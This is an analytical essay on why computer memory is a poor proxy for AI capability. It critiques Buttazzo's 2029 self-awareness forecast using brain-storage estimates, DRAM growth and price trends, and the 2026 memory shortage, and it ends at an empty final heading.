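# Why memory capacity is a poor proxy for AI capability, and what hardware-based AI timelines assume

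## A forecast built on computer memory

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, usually the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Some forecasters survey experts, and some extend trends in test scores. Others estimate how large a computer would have to be to match the human brain, then extend the past growth of computers to find the year they will reach that size. Most of these hardware-based forecasts compare brains and computers by calculations per second, but a few compare them by memory, the amount of information each can hold.

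Of the hardware-based AI forecasts, the one based on memory has the simplest arithmetic. Giorgio Buttazzo, an Italian professor of computer engineering, used it to estimate that a machine could become self-aware in 2029. His calculation appeared in *Can a Machine Ever Become Self-aware?* (Buttazzo, 2000), an essay for a Berlin film festival retrospective on artificial humans. *Artificial Consciousness* (Buttazzo, 2001) presented it to computer engineers with one number changed but the same date. *Artificial consciousness* (Buttazzo, 2008), an article for a journal on AI in medicine, repeated the 2001 calculation unchanged.

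### The arithmetic

Computers store information in bytes. A byte is eight binary digits, enough for one letter of English text, and a gigabyte is a billion bytes. The calculation concerns one kind of storage, random-access memory (RAM). RAM is a computer's working memory. It holds the programs and data the processor is currently using, and normally loses them when the power goes off. Manufacturers usually build it from chips called DRAM. A hard disk holds much more, but reading data from it takes far longer.

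On the brain's side, the unit is the synapse. A synapse is a connection between two neurons, the brain's signalling cells, and its strength can change with learning. Buttazzo took the human brain to have about 10^12 neurons with about 10^3 synapses each. Programmers who simulate such a network represent the strength of each connection by a decimal number, which in a common format takes up 4 bytes. So

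10^12 neurons × 10^3 synapses per neuron × 4 bytes per synapse = 4 × 10^15 bytes,

or 4 million gigabytes. He raised this to 5 million to leave room for the output of each neuron and for other internal states. The extra million is a round guess. It comes to a thousand bytes per neuron, whereas the essay of 2000, with a total of 8 million gigabytes, had allowed four thousand.

AI researchers call those decimal numbers parameters. An artificial neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers that control what the units do. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for Congress and the public, defines them as the learned values that determine how a model processes inputs and generates outputs. In these terms, Buttazzo gave the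 brain one parameter per synapse, or 10^15 in all.

For the computer's side he plotted the RAM of typical personal computers from 1980 onwards and found that it had grown tenfold every four years. Growth by a constant factor makes a straight line on a chart whose vertical axis counts in powers of ten. He wrote the line as

bytes = 10^((year − 1966)/4).

This gives 1 megabyte (a million bytes) for 1990 and 100 megabytes for 1998. Nothing happened to memory in 1966; that is merely where the line, extended backwards, reaches a single byte. Turned round, the formula gives a year for any amount of memory:

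year = 1966 + 4 log10(bytes).

Here log10 is the power of ten that gives the number in brackets. For 5 × 10^15 bytes it is 15.70. Four times that is 62.8, so the answer is 2028.8, which rounds to 2029.

The earlier essay's figure of 8 million gigabytes gives a date of 2029.6. A requirement 60 per cent larger delays the date by about ten months, because the date depends on the logarithm of the requirement. Doubling the requirement adds 1.2 years, and multiplying it by ten adds four, whatever the starting figure. If computer memory grows tenfold every four years, a machine with a tenth of the required memory today is four years away from having enough, and one with a hundredth is eight years away. Buttazzo could therefore be badly wrong about the brain and still be nearly right about the year, which is much of the method's appeal.

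An error in the growth rate changes the forecast date far more, because the rate multiplies the whole logarithm. There was reason to doubt the rate even in 2001. In the same article, Buttazzo cited Moore's law, the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling, and put the doubling time at 18 months. At that pace, the number grows tenfold in five years, while Buttazzo's trend line for RAM grows tenfold in four. The table below starts from 100 megabytes in 1998 and varies both the memory requirement and the growth rate.

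| Memory required | Tenfold every 4 years | Tenfold every 5 years | Tenfold every 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million gigabytes | 2025 | 2031 | 2052 |
| 5 million gigabytes | 2029 | 2036 | 2060 |
| 50 million gigabytes | 2033 | 2041 | 2068 |

A hundredfold change in the estimate for the brain moves the forecast date by eight years (first column), while halving the growth rate moves it by about thirty-one years (middle row).

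### A precondition for self-awareness

Buttazzo did not mean this as a forecast of machine intelligence. He held that intelligence shows in outward behaviour, which tests can measure, while self-awareness is an internal state that only its possessor can verify. He wrote that machines might come to equal people in many fields, but that this alone would not show whether they were self-aware.

What he dated was a precondition. Less complex brains seem unable to produce conscious thought, he argued, so consciousness looks like a step that appears once a brain is complex enough, and the human brain marks where the step lies. A network that is to become self-aware must then be at least as complex as a human brain, and the computer that runs it needs memory to match. I

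t is a doubtful premise. Many people think that apes and dogs are conscious, and if they are right the step lies lower. Even if he placed it correctly, it is a fact about brains that evolution built, and a network on some other plan might manage with fewer connections.

He cautioned that the date marked a condition that was "necessary but not sufficient", because millions of gigabytes would not by themselves make a machine self-aware. That would also take progress in the theory of neural networks and in the biology of the mind, and he did not think a precise estimate was possible for either.

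A necessary condition is one without which a thing cannot happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the example of water and oxygen, which are necessary for human life, though a place can have both and no people. A sufficient condition guarantees the thing, as being an elephant guarantees having a trunk in another of the entry's examples. If self-awareness requires 5 million gigabytes of memory and computers reach that capacity in 2029, self-awareness cannot arrive before 2029, but it could arrive a century later or never. The forecast could give a date by which self-awareness must arrive only if that much memory were sufficient for it.

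People who use memory to forecast AI mostly treat it as a proxy, a quantity measured in place of another that is harder to measure, because the two tend to move together. A proxy need be neither necessary nor sufficient for what it stands in for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Lambert, who has a knack for spotting which seminars will be good. His presence is a reason to think a seminar is good, even if he contributes nothing to it, but the inference fails if he starts attending for other reasons. Memory could be a sign of AI capability in the same way, because an organisation that buys a lot of it probably also buys processors, collects data and hires researchers. Anyone who relies on memory as a sign assumes that these investments will continue to grow together.

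Buttazzo himself has moved the date from a precondition towards a prediction. His memory calculation gave only an earliest date, and it concerned consciousness rather than intelligence. In *Rise of artificial general intelligence*, Buttazzo (2023) first recalled 2029 as a possible date for the conditions that conscious machines require. Later in the article, he listed his 2001 paper among predictions that the "singularity", which he defined as the moment when machines match human intelligence in all activities, could come around 2030. He concluded that machines would reach this point around 2030, though technical shortcomings and regulation might delay it to between 2040 and 2050. He based this forecast on growth curves by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and he still denied that human-level intelligence implies consciousness.

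### What an AI timeline has to assume

Treating 2029 as the year of human-level AI means assuming that the figure for the brain is right, that memory will keep growing at the old rate, that the personal computer is the relevant machine, and that the necessary computation, data and algorithms will be available when the memory is.

The forecast is least sensitive to errors in its estimate of the brain's storage. That estimate depends on correct counts of neurons and of synapses per neuron, and on 4 bytes being enough to record everything a synapse does. Other estimates differ from Buttazzo's by large factors, but at his growth rate even a large factor changes the predicted date by only a few years. A deeper doubt is whether the brain is the right target at all, since a machine may do a task well without anything like the brain's equipment for it. When the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world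 chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it examined 200 million positions a second, and Buttazzo himself attributed the victory to speed and a clever search method.

Buttazzo anticipated the objection that he was extending a growth trend without asking what might end it. Chip companies then expected Moore's law to last another 15 to 20 years, until about 2020, when transistors would be the size of a few atoms. His formula gives a typical computer some 32,000 gigabytes in that year, so the remaining increase in his forecast, a factor of about 160, had to come from whatever replaced the ordinary chip. He mentioned three-dimensional chips, optical computing and quantum computing. He trusted that a replacement would emerge because Kurzweil and Moravec had found exponential growth in computers since long before the integrated circuit, with a new technology taking over each time an old one reached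 its limits. However, their evidence concerned computing power, while his formula requires memory capacity to keep growing exponentially. It implies that a typical personal computer in 2026 has a million gigabytes of RAM, far more than real machines have.

The choice of machine matters more than he allowed. He granted that personal computers were not the best technology of their day, and that one could also link many computers or use disk space in place of RAM. He thought such changes would bring the date forward by only a few years. That is right for a machine with ten times the memory of a personal computer, which reaches the mark four years sooner. But a machine with a thousand times the memory reaches it twelve years sooner, in 2017. By the formula, 50 million personal computers of 1998 together already held 5 million gigabytes. The date depends almost entirely on what counts as a single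 computer, and for AI the relevant one is whatever the best-funded developers can assemble.

That leaves computation, data and algorithms. Computation is measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs per second. Buttazzo's memory calculation includes no such figure, which was reasonable for the question he was asking. He argued that speed matters for keeping up with events in the physical world but should not affect the result of a computation, so a slow brain might experience time differently and still be self-aware. This argument does not apply to a forecast of useful AI, because a program that needs a century to answer a question has no practical ability to answer it, however much it can store.

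Making the stored parameters useful also takes computation. They start out arbitrary, and the network can do nothing of interest until it is trained. In training, a computer runs the network on a very large number of examples and gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. According to USCC, this is often the most computation-intensive part of building a model, and the quality, quantity and diversity of the training data strongly affect the model's performance. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a blog summary of an international scientific assessment, reports that the largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26 FLOP. It attributes the recent advance of AI to more computation, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets.

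The largest assumption in a timeline concerns algorithms, the procedures by which a network learns and computes, because the timeline must include a date for theoretical progress that Buttazzo had declined to date. The history he gave two decades later supports his caution. Buttazzo recalled that until the end of the twentieth century, researchers had great difficulty training networks with more than four layers. He listed several causes of the field's revival in the 2000s, none of them larger RAM: solutions to the problems that had blocked the training of deeper networks, graphics chips that engineers had adapted to the necessary arithmetic, and large companies with enormous amounts of data and money to invest.

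## How many bytes a brain holds

Buttazzo's predicted date would change much only if his estimate of the brain's memory, 5 million gigabytes, were very wrong. Published estimates do differ that widely, and one of the best known is 40 million times smaller than his.

No instrument can read out the contents of a brain, so researchers estimate how much it holds in two ways. Some test how much people retain. Others count synapses and multiply by the information each could hold. Both groups measure information in bits, or binary digits, and there are eight bits in a byte. One bit is also the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

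### Measuring what people retain

The small estimate comes from *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986), in which Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, estimated from behaviour how much information an adult retains. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle described the experiments in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988). Participants read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later, they answered true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, in which even a vague memory helps. Often a second group answered the same questions without having seen the material, and the difference in scores showed how much the first group had remembered rather than guessed. Landauer converted the result into bits and divided by the time allowed for memorising. He got very nearly two bits per second for every kind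 of material.

The conversion into bits requires an assumption about storage. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reports that Landauer assumed each picture is stored under a random code. If the codes were short, a new picture's code would often match an old one's, and people would wrongly recognise the new picture. Rarer mistakes therefore imply longer codes. Landauer estimated 10 to 14 bits per picture, and a later large experiment by Brady and colleagues gave 13.8.

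Someone who stores two bits every waking second for 70 years accumulates about 3 billion bits, or 370 megabytes. Landauer also allowed for forgetting, and his various estimates were around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. Merkle thought the figure was accurate to within about a factor of ten.

Later work on related quantities also gives small numbers. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that an adult has learned 12.5 million bits of information about the English language, nearly all of it word meanings. Grammar made up about 700 bits. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed measurements of how fast people take in information and act on it, from typing to Tetris, and estimated the rate at roughly 10 bits per second. Memory champions work at similar rates. One record holder memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, about 5 bits per second. Another memorised the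 order of a shuffled pack of cards, which has about 2^226 possibilities, in 12.74 seconds, about 18 bits per second. A person who took in 10 bits per second for 80 years, never slept and forgot nothing would end up with about 3 gigabytes, which would fit on a thumb drive, as the neuroscience site BrainFacts (2025) reported.

Merkle pointed out that Landauer had not measured the learning of skills such as cycling. In Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, the memory researcher Paul Reber argued that a brain also holds a great deal its owner is not aware of, including how to speak and move. Zheng and Meister reply that unconscious learning may add very little. They cite kittens that experimenters had raised among vertical stripes, whose visual brains partly rewired to suit. Even a perfect adjustment, from edges at all angles to edges within a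 40-degree range, amounts to log2(180/40), or about two bits. Their reply is fair for the general look of a scene, which a few numbers can describe, but it does not settle how much information goes into a skill such as riding a bicycle.

### Counting neurons and synapses

Estimates from anatomy start with the number of neurons. Nowinski (2024) compiled the published counts in *On human nanoscale synaptome*. Many textbooks give 100 billion, while more robust counting methods give 86.1 billion. The lowest published figure is 30 billion, and adding up the highest figures for each part of the brain yields 138 billion. Buttazzo's figure of 10^12 is about twelve times too high. Correcting that number alone brings his date forward from 2029 to 2024.

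The number of synapses is less certain. A standard textbook puts the total at 10^14, or about a thousand per neuron. Other sources in Nowinski's survey give up to 15,000 per neuron, and one study of small blocks of cortex found an average of nearly 30,000. Those blocks may not be typical of the whole brain, since most neurons are in the cerebellum. One source counts 1.5 × 10^14 synapses in the neocortex alone, which is more than the textbook total for the whole brain. AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain*, a page by a research group that studies the future of AI, uses 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14. Buttazzo's total of 10^15 is therefore probably three to ten times too high, a smaller error than the one in his neuron count.

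### Measuring a synapse

The number of bits per synapse was long a guess. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) found a way to estimate it from anatomy in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. The synapses they studied sit on spines, tiny knobs on the branches where a neuron receives signals, and stronger synapses have larger spine heads. If learning adjusts a synapse's strength only roughly, small differences in size carry no information, so the team needed to know how precisely learning adjusts it.

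In electron-microscope reconstructions of the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, a single axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's outgoing signals) sometimes formed two synapses on the same receiving branch. Both synapses had received the same signals on the same branch, so any difference in size between them must come from imprecision. In 17 such pairs from three rats, the spine heads (the bulbs on the receiving side of the synapses) were nearly identical in size. The typical spread within a pair, meaning the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 8.3 per cent, compared with 39 per cent where one axon touched two different branches.

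The spine heads ranged over a factor of 60 in volume. The team then calculated how many sizes fit into that range if an ideal observer is to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 per cent of the time, a common threshold in research on perception:

number of sizes = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26.

The 1.015 is the 69 per cent threshold expressed in standard deviations. Each size is about 17 per cent larger than the one below it, and identifying one of 26 sizes takes log2 26 = 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76 per cent gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits, so the choice of threshold barely changes the number of bits.

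The small sample matters more. Four researchers, three of them from the original team, reanalysed the rat data in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024). They used ten pairs, with a typical spread of 12 per cent, and a wider range of spine sizes. They found 24 distinguishable sizes and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits. This is close to the earlier result, but the standard error on the number of sizes was more than five.

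A different method gives less. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, gathered published measurements of spines from mice, rats, cats, monkeys, humans and several other mammals. They had no matched pairs. Instead they calculated the entropy of the sizes, a measure of how much one learns on being told the size of a randomly chosen spine:

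H ≈ h − log2 Δx.

Here h grows with the spread of sizes, and Δx is the smallest difference in size that counts. Halving Δx adds one bit whatever the sizes of the spines, so the estimate depends on the choice of Δx. Karbowski and Urban derived theirs from random fluctuations in actin, a protein that gives the spine its structure. For volumes and surface areas they got 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine, or 4 to 10 distinguishable sizes. In the rat hippocampus, spine volume held 2.7 to 2.8 bits, and they attributed the gap from 4.7 bits to their different method. Making Δx 50 per cent larger or smaller changed the number of bits by as much as 40 per cent.

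They found more information in spine length, 4 to 5 bits on average. But Bartol and colleagues had found that paired synapses did not match well in the length of the neck, the stalk that joins the spine head to the branch. Much of the variation in spine length may therefore be noise, which entropy alone cannot distinguish from a record of experience.

A brain with 100 trillion synapses would hold about 59,000 gigabytes at 4.7 bits per synapse, or 24,000 at 1.9 bits. Scientific American reported the 2015 result as "around a quadrillion bytes", or a million gigabytes, which is 17 times the 4.7-bit figure, even though the article used the same number of synapses. It also reported a tenfold rise over an older scheme with three synapse sizes. The number of sizes rose about ninefold, but the number of bits per synapse rose only threefold, from 1.6 to 4.7. Bartol told the magazine that a precise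 figure for the whole brain was a long way off. AI Impacts reports that computational neuroscientists commonly put the figure at 10,000 to 100,000 gigabytes, and traces this range to an assumption of about one byte per synapse.

### States, retrieval and content

The synapse-based figure of 4.7 × 10^14 bits is nearly half a million times the figure of 10^9 bits from memory tests. Both could be right, because they measure different things.

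Multiplying the number of synapses by 4.7 bits measures how many physical states an observer with a perfect microscope could tell apart. This calculation treats every synapse as independent, but the 2015 experiment shows that some are not, because two paired synapses of the same size hold one value twice. Merkle argued more generally that the brain is highly redundant and that the existence of a synapse does not show that it adds to memory.

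A brain can read its synapses only by sending signals through them, and a signal often arrives at a synapse without releasing any transmitter. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that responds to one signal in ten would need about 1,300 signals for the random failures to average out to the precision they had measured with a microscope. That would take about 22 minutes at one signal per second.

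Networks also lose information as they fill up. In the Willshaw network, a standard model of memory, each synapse is either off or on. Storing a memory switches on the synapses between neurons that were active together, and presenting part of the memory later reactivates the rest. Each new memory switches on more synapses, until a partial cue also activates neurons that do not belong to the memory. When all the synapses are on, no memory can be retrieved, although each synapse still has two possible states. Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues (2014), in *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, point out that plausible models of this kind have a hard limit on how many bits per synapse a network can store in synaptic strengths and retrieve, even if each strength could take infinitely many values.

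Researchers who study such networks therefore measure capacity by what the network can recall. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, calculated how many patterns a network can store and how many bits per synapse this amounts to. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, studied synapses with a limited number of strengths, where new memories overwrite old ones. They found that capacity depends on the number of strengths, the number of synapses and how many neurons are active at once. The theory is still unfinished. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) proposed a framework for measuring the information in the connections themselves, on the grounds that none existed.

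Landauer's estimate of 10^9 bits is smaller still because it counts only what a person learned from experience and could still use in a test. He knew that synapses could hold far more, and he speculated that the surplus lets people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively. If he was right, a machine with room only for the facts would lack the extra capacity that this kind of retrieval needs.

### Wiring, and the four-byte number

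All the synapse estimates so far count only the strength of each connection. But brains also grow and remove synapses throughout life, so they can store information in which neurons are connected. If a new synapse could go to any of 10,000 neighbouring neurons, choosing one stores log2 10,000 = 13.3 bits, nearly three times the 4.7 bits for strength. Knoblauch and colleagues argue on these grounds that the brain may store far more in the choice of connections than in their strengths.

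Nowinski calculated how much storage a complete list of the brain's connections would take. The full version that records only which neurons and which of their terminals are connected needs 14 bytes per synapse. Adding positions and sizes raises this to 46 bytes. The total ranges from 140,000 to 95 million gigabytes, depending on the neuron count, the synapse count and the level of detail. These figures measure the size of a map of the brain, and much of what the map records may have no bearing on what the person knows.

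Buttazzo's estimate leaves out the memory needed to record which neurons connect to which. Some artificial networks don't need this record, because every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, and a parameter's position in the table shows which two units it joins. His simulated brain does need it, because each of its 10^12 neurons connects to only about a thousand others. The address of one neuron out of 10^12 takes up 40 bits, or 5 bytes, which is more than the 4 bytes he allowed for the strength of the connection. Including these addresses doubles his total to 10 million gigabytes and moves his date to 2030.

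The figure of 4 bytes per synapse is a programming convention, not a measurement. Four bytes, or 32 bits, can distinguish about 4 billion values, but Bartol and colleagues found 26 distinguishable synaptic strengths, which take about 4.7 bits to store. Using 4.7 bits instead of 32 moves the projected date 3.3 years earlier.

### The estimates as dates

The table below uses Buttazzo's formula to convert these estimates into dates. It includes an old estimate by the mathematician John von Neumann, reported by Merkle, that all the nerve impulses in a brain over a lifetime amount to 10^20 bits. Merkle considered this almost certainly too high as an estimate of memory.

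| Quantity | Source | Bytes | Year by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an adult remembers | Landauer | 1.25 × 10^8 | 1998 |
| 10 bits per second for 80 years | Rate from Zheng and Meister | 3.2 × 10^9 | 2004 |
| 10^14 synapses at 1.9 bits | Low end of Karbowski and Urban | 2.4 × 10^13 | 2020 |
| 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits | Bartol and colleagues | 5.9 × 10^13 | 2021 |
| 3.2 × 10^14 synapses at one byte | AI Impacts | 3.2 × 10^14 | 2024 |
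| 10^15 synapses at 4 bytes, plus extras | Buttazzo | 5 × 10^15 | 2029 |
| Most detailed map of the connections | Highest case in Nowinski | 9.5 × 10^16 | 2034 |
| All nerve impulses in a lifetime | Von Neumann, as told by Merkle | 1.25 × 10^19 | 2042 |

The formula gives a date between 2020 and 2024 whether a synapse holds 1.9 bits or a whole byte, and whether the brain has 1 × 10^14 or 3 × 10^14 synapses. But counting what a person remembers, rather than what the synapses could hold, lowers the storage estimate by more than five powers of ten. At four years per power of ten, that moves the date more than two decades earlier. The gap comes from a choice about what a machine needs to match, so better microscopes will not close it. Anyone who uses the formula has to make that choice first, and it largely determines the date.

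Merkle concluded from Landauer's figure that a device with human skills would need little more hardware than existed in 1988, "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware". By 1998, according to Buttazzo's trend line, an ordinary personal computer had 100 megabytes of RAM, about as much as Landauer's estimate of a lifetime's memories, but no such computer came near a person's abilities. Either Landauer's 10^9 bits leave out most of what a brain needs to store, or the computers of 1998 lacked something other than storage.

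## Whether memory grows as fast as predicted

Buttazzo's formula gives a typical personal computer of 2026 a million gigabytes of RAM. Real ones have about 16.

Valve, which runs the Steam games store, surveys its customers' computers every month, providing one estimate of how much memory computers actually have. ITHome's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026), a Chinese news report on the November 2026 survey, gives 16 gigabytes as the most common amount, at 41 per cent of machines, followed by 32 gigabytes at 37 per cent. Two months earlier 32 gigabytes had briefly led, according to Tom's Hardware's *32GB dethrones 16GB as top RAM capacity in gaming rigs* (2026), which also describes the survey as far from scientific. It covers only people who play games, and they tend to buy more memory than office workers do. New laptops have less on average. In figures that TechPowerUp republished, the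 market research firm TrendForce put their average at 10.5 gigabytes in 2023 and 11.8 in 2024, and expected about 0.8 more in 2025. Sixteen gigabytes is therefore a fair estimate for a typical computer, though it may be too high.

The formula's prediction is therefore too high by a factor of about 60,000 for a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, or 30,000 for one with 32. The formula also predicts that personal computers would reach 16 gigabytes in late 2006, so they are twenty years behind the prediction.

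Memory grew from the formula's 1998 figure of 100 megabytes to 16 gigabytes in 28 years, a 160-fold increase, or tenfold every 12.7 years. Reaching 5 million gigabytes requires a further 312,500-fold increase, or about five and a half powers of ten. At that rate, this would take another 70 years, which moves the date from 2029 to 2096.

The date depends somewhat on the endpoints chosen. Measuring from 2000, when the formula gives 316 megabytes, makes growth even slower and moves the date to 2110. Taking 32 gigabytes as today's typical amount gives 2084 or 2093, depending on the starting year. All of these dates are more than 50 years after the original one.

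### The waiting time

The same calculation works for any quantity that grows by a constant factor:

years to wait = log10(required / present) / (orders of magnitude gained per year).

Buttazzo's line rises by 0.25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, and the refitted line rises by 0.079. In 1998, the required memory was 5 × 10^7 times the amount at the time, a gap of 7.7 orders of magnitude. At Buttazzo's rate, memory would close that gap in 7.7 / 0.25, or about 31, years.

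Halving the growth rate of memory doubles the time needed to reach any target, so the delay is longer for more distant targets. A tenfold increase would take eight years instead of four. Buttazzo's target, which was 7.7 orders of magnitude away in 1998, would take 62 years instead of 31. A forecast that uses the wrong growth rate can therefore be fairly accurate for next year's computers and still be decades off for a distant target.

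The error in the predicted capacity grows in a similar way. The old and new lines diverge by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. After four years the gap is a factor of five, so the prediction would have seemed mildly optimistic in 2002. After 28 years the gap is a factor of 62,500.

Slower memory growth also makes the predicted date more sensitive to errors in the estimate of the brain's storage. A tenfold error moved the date by four years at the original growth rate, but moves it by almost thirteen at the refitted rate. On Buttazzo's original line, the lowest synapse-based estimate, 1.9 bits for each of 10^14 synapses, gave a date of 2020, nine years before his own. Starting from a 16-gigabyte machine and using the refitted rate, the lower estimate gives 2066 and Buttazzo's gives 2096, a gap of 30 years.

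### Why growth slowed

The amount of RAM in a personal computer is roughly the buyer's memory budget divided by the price per byte. That price fell very fast during the years of data behind Buttazzo's chart. John McCallum, a retired computer science professor, collected memory prices going back to 1957, and *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reprints his list. A gigabyte cost $6.48 million in January 1980 and $176,167 in January 1987. That is a tenfold drop about every four and a half years, close to the rate at which Buttazzo found RAM growing.

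DRAM prices fell more slowly after 2010. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* found that inflation-adjusted prices in McCallum's data fell tenfold every 5.1 years over the whole period, but only 15 per cent a year from 2010, or tenfold every 14 years. In a second dataset, from the market research group Objective Analysis, prices fell 12 per cent a year after 2010, or tenfold every 18.5 years.

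Dayo, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *The Future of Memory* that the cost per byte of DRAM has been flat for over a decade, and that no roadmap exists to cut it significantly within five years. But by Ma and Patterson's figures, the cost of a given capacity of DDR4, a common type of ordinary DRAM, fell by 46% between 2022 and 2025. At that rate, which is less than half the old one, the cost would fall tenfold in about eleven years. Three years are weak evidence of a trend, though, because DRAM prices swing between gluts and shortages.

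The trouble starts with how DRAM stores a bit. *3D MPSoC with On-Chip Cache Support* (2025) describes a DRAM cell as one capacitor and one transistor. The capacitor stores a one when charged and a zero when empty, and the transistor works as a gate between the capacitor and a data line. To read the bit, the chip opens the gate and senses whether a current flows. The charge leaks away between readings, so the chip has to read and rewrite every cell periodically to keep the data.

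Other things being equal, a smaller capacitor holds less charge, so the circuit that reads it must pick out a weaker signal from more noise. *Memory-Centric Computing* (2025) reports that small cells lose their data sooner as a result, so the chip must refresh them more often and use error-correcting codes. They are also more vulnerable to RowHammer, a fault in which repeated access to one row of cells corrupts data in neighbouring rows.

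Manufacturers can keep the charge up by making the capacitor taller as it gets narrower. However, Dayo and colleagues write that the main constraints include the cost of etching these tall, thin shapes and the complicated transistors that keep leakage low. They write that cells still shrink with each new generation of chips but no longer get cheaper to make.

Growth in chip capacity has slowed as well. In 2014 manufacturers introduced DRAM chips that held 8 gigabits, or one gigabyte. Ma and Patterson report that a fourfold gain over those chips will take more than ten years, whereas earlier fourfold gains took three to six. At those rates, the tenfold gain that Buttazzo uses as his measure used to take five to ten years and now takes more than sixteen. Chip capacity alone therefore never grew as fast as his line, and computer makers must have made up the difference by putting more chips in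 each computer.

The table applies each of these rates to a 16-gigabyte computer from 2026. The rows based on price assume that buyers keep spending the same amount on memory.

| Growth rate | Years per factor of ten | Year it reaches 5 million gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Buttazzo's line | 4 | 2048 |
| RAM of a typical computer, 1998–2026 | 12.7 | 2096 |
| Price since 2010, McCallum's data | 14 | 2103 |
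| Capacity of a DRAM chip since 2014 | more than 16 | after 2117 |
| Price since 2010, Objective Analysis data | 18.5 | 2128 |

Even a full return to the old rate tomorrow would give 2048, because the lost ground remains lost.

Engineers have ideas for denser chips. They measure a cell's area in units of F², where F is roughly the size of the smallest feature the manufacturing process can make. According to *NOVA* (2026), cells have shrunk from 8F² to 6F², and the newest generation in mass production has features of about 11.3 nanometres. The next planned step is a 4F² cell with an upright transistor. *First Demonstration of Flip DRAM from Process, Architecture to System* (2026) proposes a 2F² cell, which would fit three times as many cells into the same area as today's layout. That threefold gain would cover less than two years of growth at Buttazzo's rate, and his prediction required such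 gains to continue for three decades.

Manufacturers can also increase capacity by stacking chips. Ma and Patterson list stacks of up to 16 chips in 2026, and *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025) reports that packaging difficulties and cost will keep stacks from growing beyond 20. A more radical option is to build many layers of cells within one chip, as manufacturers already do for flash, the memory in solid-state drives. The Flip DRAM researchers point out that this is harder with DRAM because it has to be fast. Each control line can therefore serve far fewer cells than in flash, and the contacts at the edge of the stack take up more area per cell. Dayo and colleagues say that the cost of such chips is unknown. Three-dimensional chips may still do what Buttazzo hoped, but they did not arrive in time to keep RAM growing as fast as he predicted.

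Limited demand probably contributed too, since a buyer whose programs run well in 16 gigabytes has little reason to pay for 160. The game Minecraft's system requirements stayed the same for 17 years until its recommended memory rose to 16 gigabytes in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

### The shortage of 2026

Memory prices had been falling slowly, but in 2026 they rose sharply. The cause, as the market research firm IDC (2025) described it in December 2025, was that the major manufacturers had moved production from memory for phones and personal computers to the more profitable kinds that AI data centres use. These include high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked DRAM placed next to an AI chip so that the chip can read data quickly.

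DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price service, expected contract prices for laptop DRAM to rise by over 80 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. In March, TrendForce (2026) estimated that the price of a $900 laptop could rise by nearly 40 per cent if manufacturers and shops kept their margins, because both memory and processors were getting more expensive. By August, memory cost as much per unit as it had in 2007, according to a comparison by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire reported in TechSpot (2026). The same article cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that prices had risen more than 400 per cent since the start of 2024.

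Phone shipments fell 22% to 255.3 million units in the third quarter of 2026, a record drop according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). The table gives IDC's December forecasts, as reported in Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), with year-on-year changes in brackets.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.09 billion (−14%) | 953 million (−12.6%) |
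| Average phone price | $586 (+28.7%) | $682 (+16.5%) |
| Personal computers shipped | 255 million (−13.9%) | 227 million (−11.2%) |

IDC also expected the average price of a personal computer in the last quarter of 2026 to be 34.8 per cent higher than a year earlier. It expected no relief before the second half of 2028, and thought that even then new factories would serve AI and server customers first. The head of SK Hynix, a large Korean memory maker, expects demand to exceed supply beyond 2030. Some manufacturers have gone back to selling laptops with 8 gigabytes of RAM, including Microsoft, which had earlier called 16 the practical starting point. The typical new computer could therefore have less RAM for a while.

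The shortage explains very little of the 60,000-fold gap, though. Even if memory had cost a fifth as much and every computer had five times as much of it as a result, 80 gigabytes instead of 16, the formula's prediction would still be 12,500 times too high. Most of the gap already existed before AI companies began buying memory on this scale.

Manufacturers are still making memory, but much of it now goes into machines very different from personal computers. IDC estimates that AI orders and multi-year contracts take up roughly half of the manufacturers' available capacity.

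### Which computer to count

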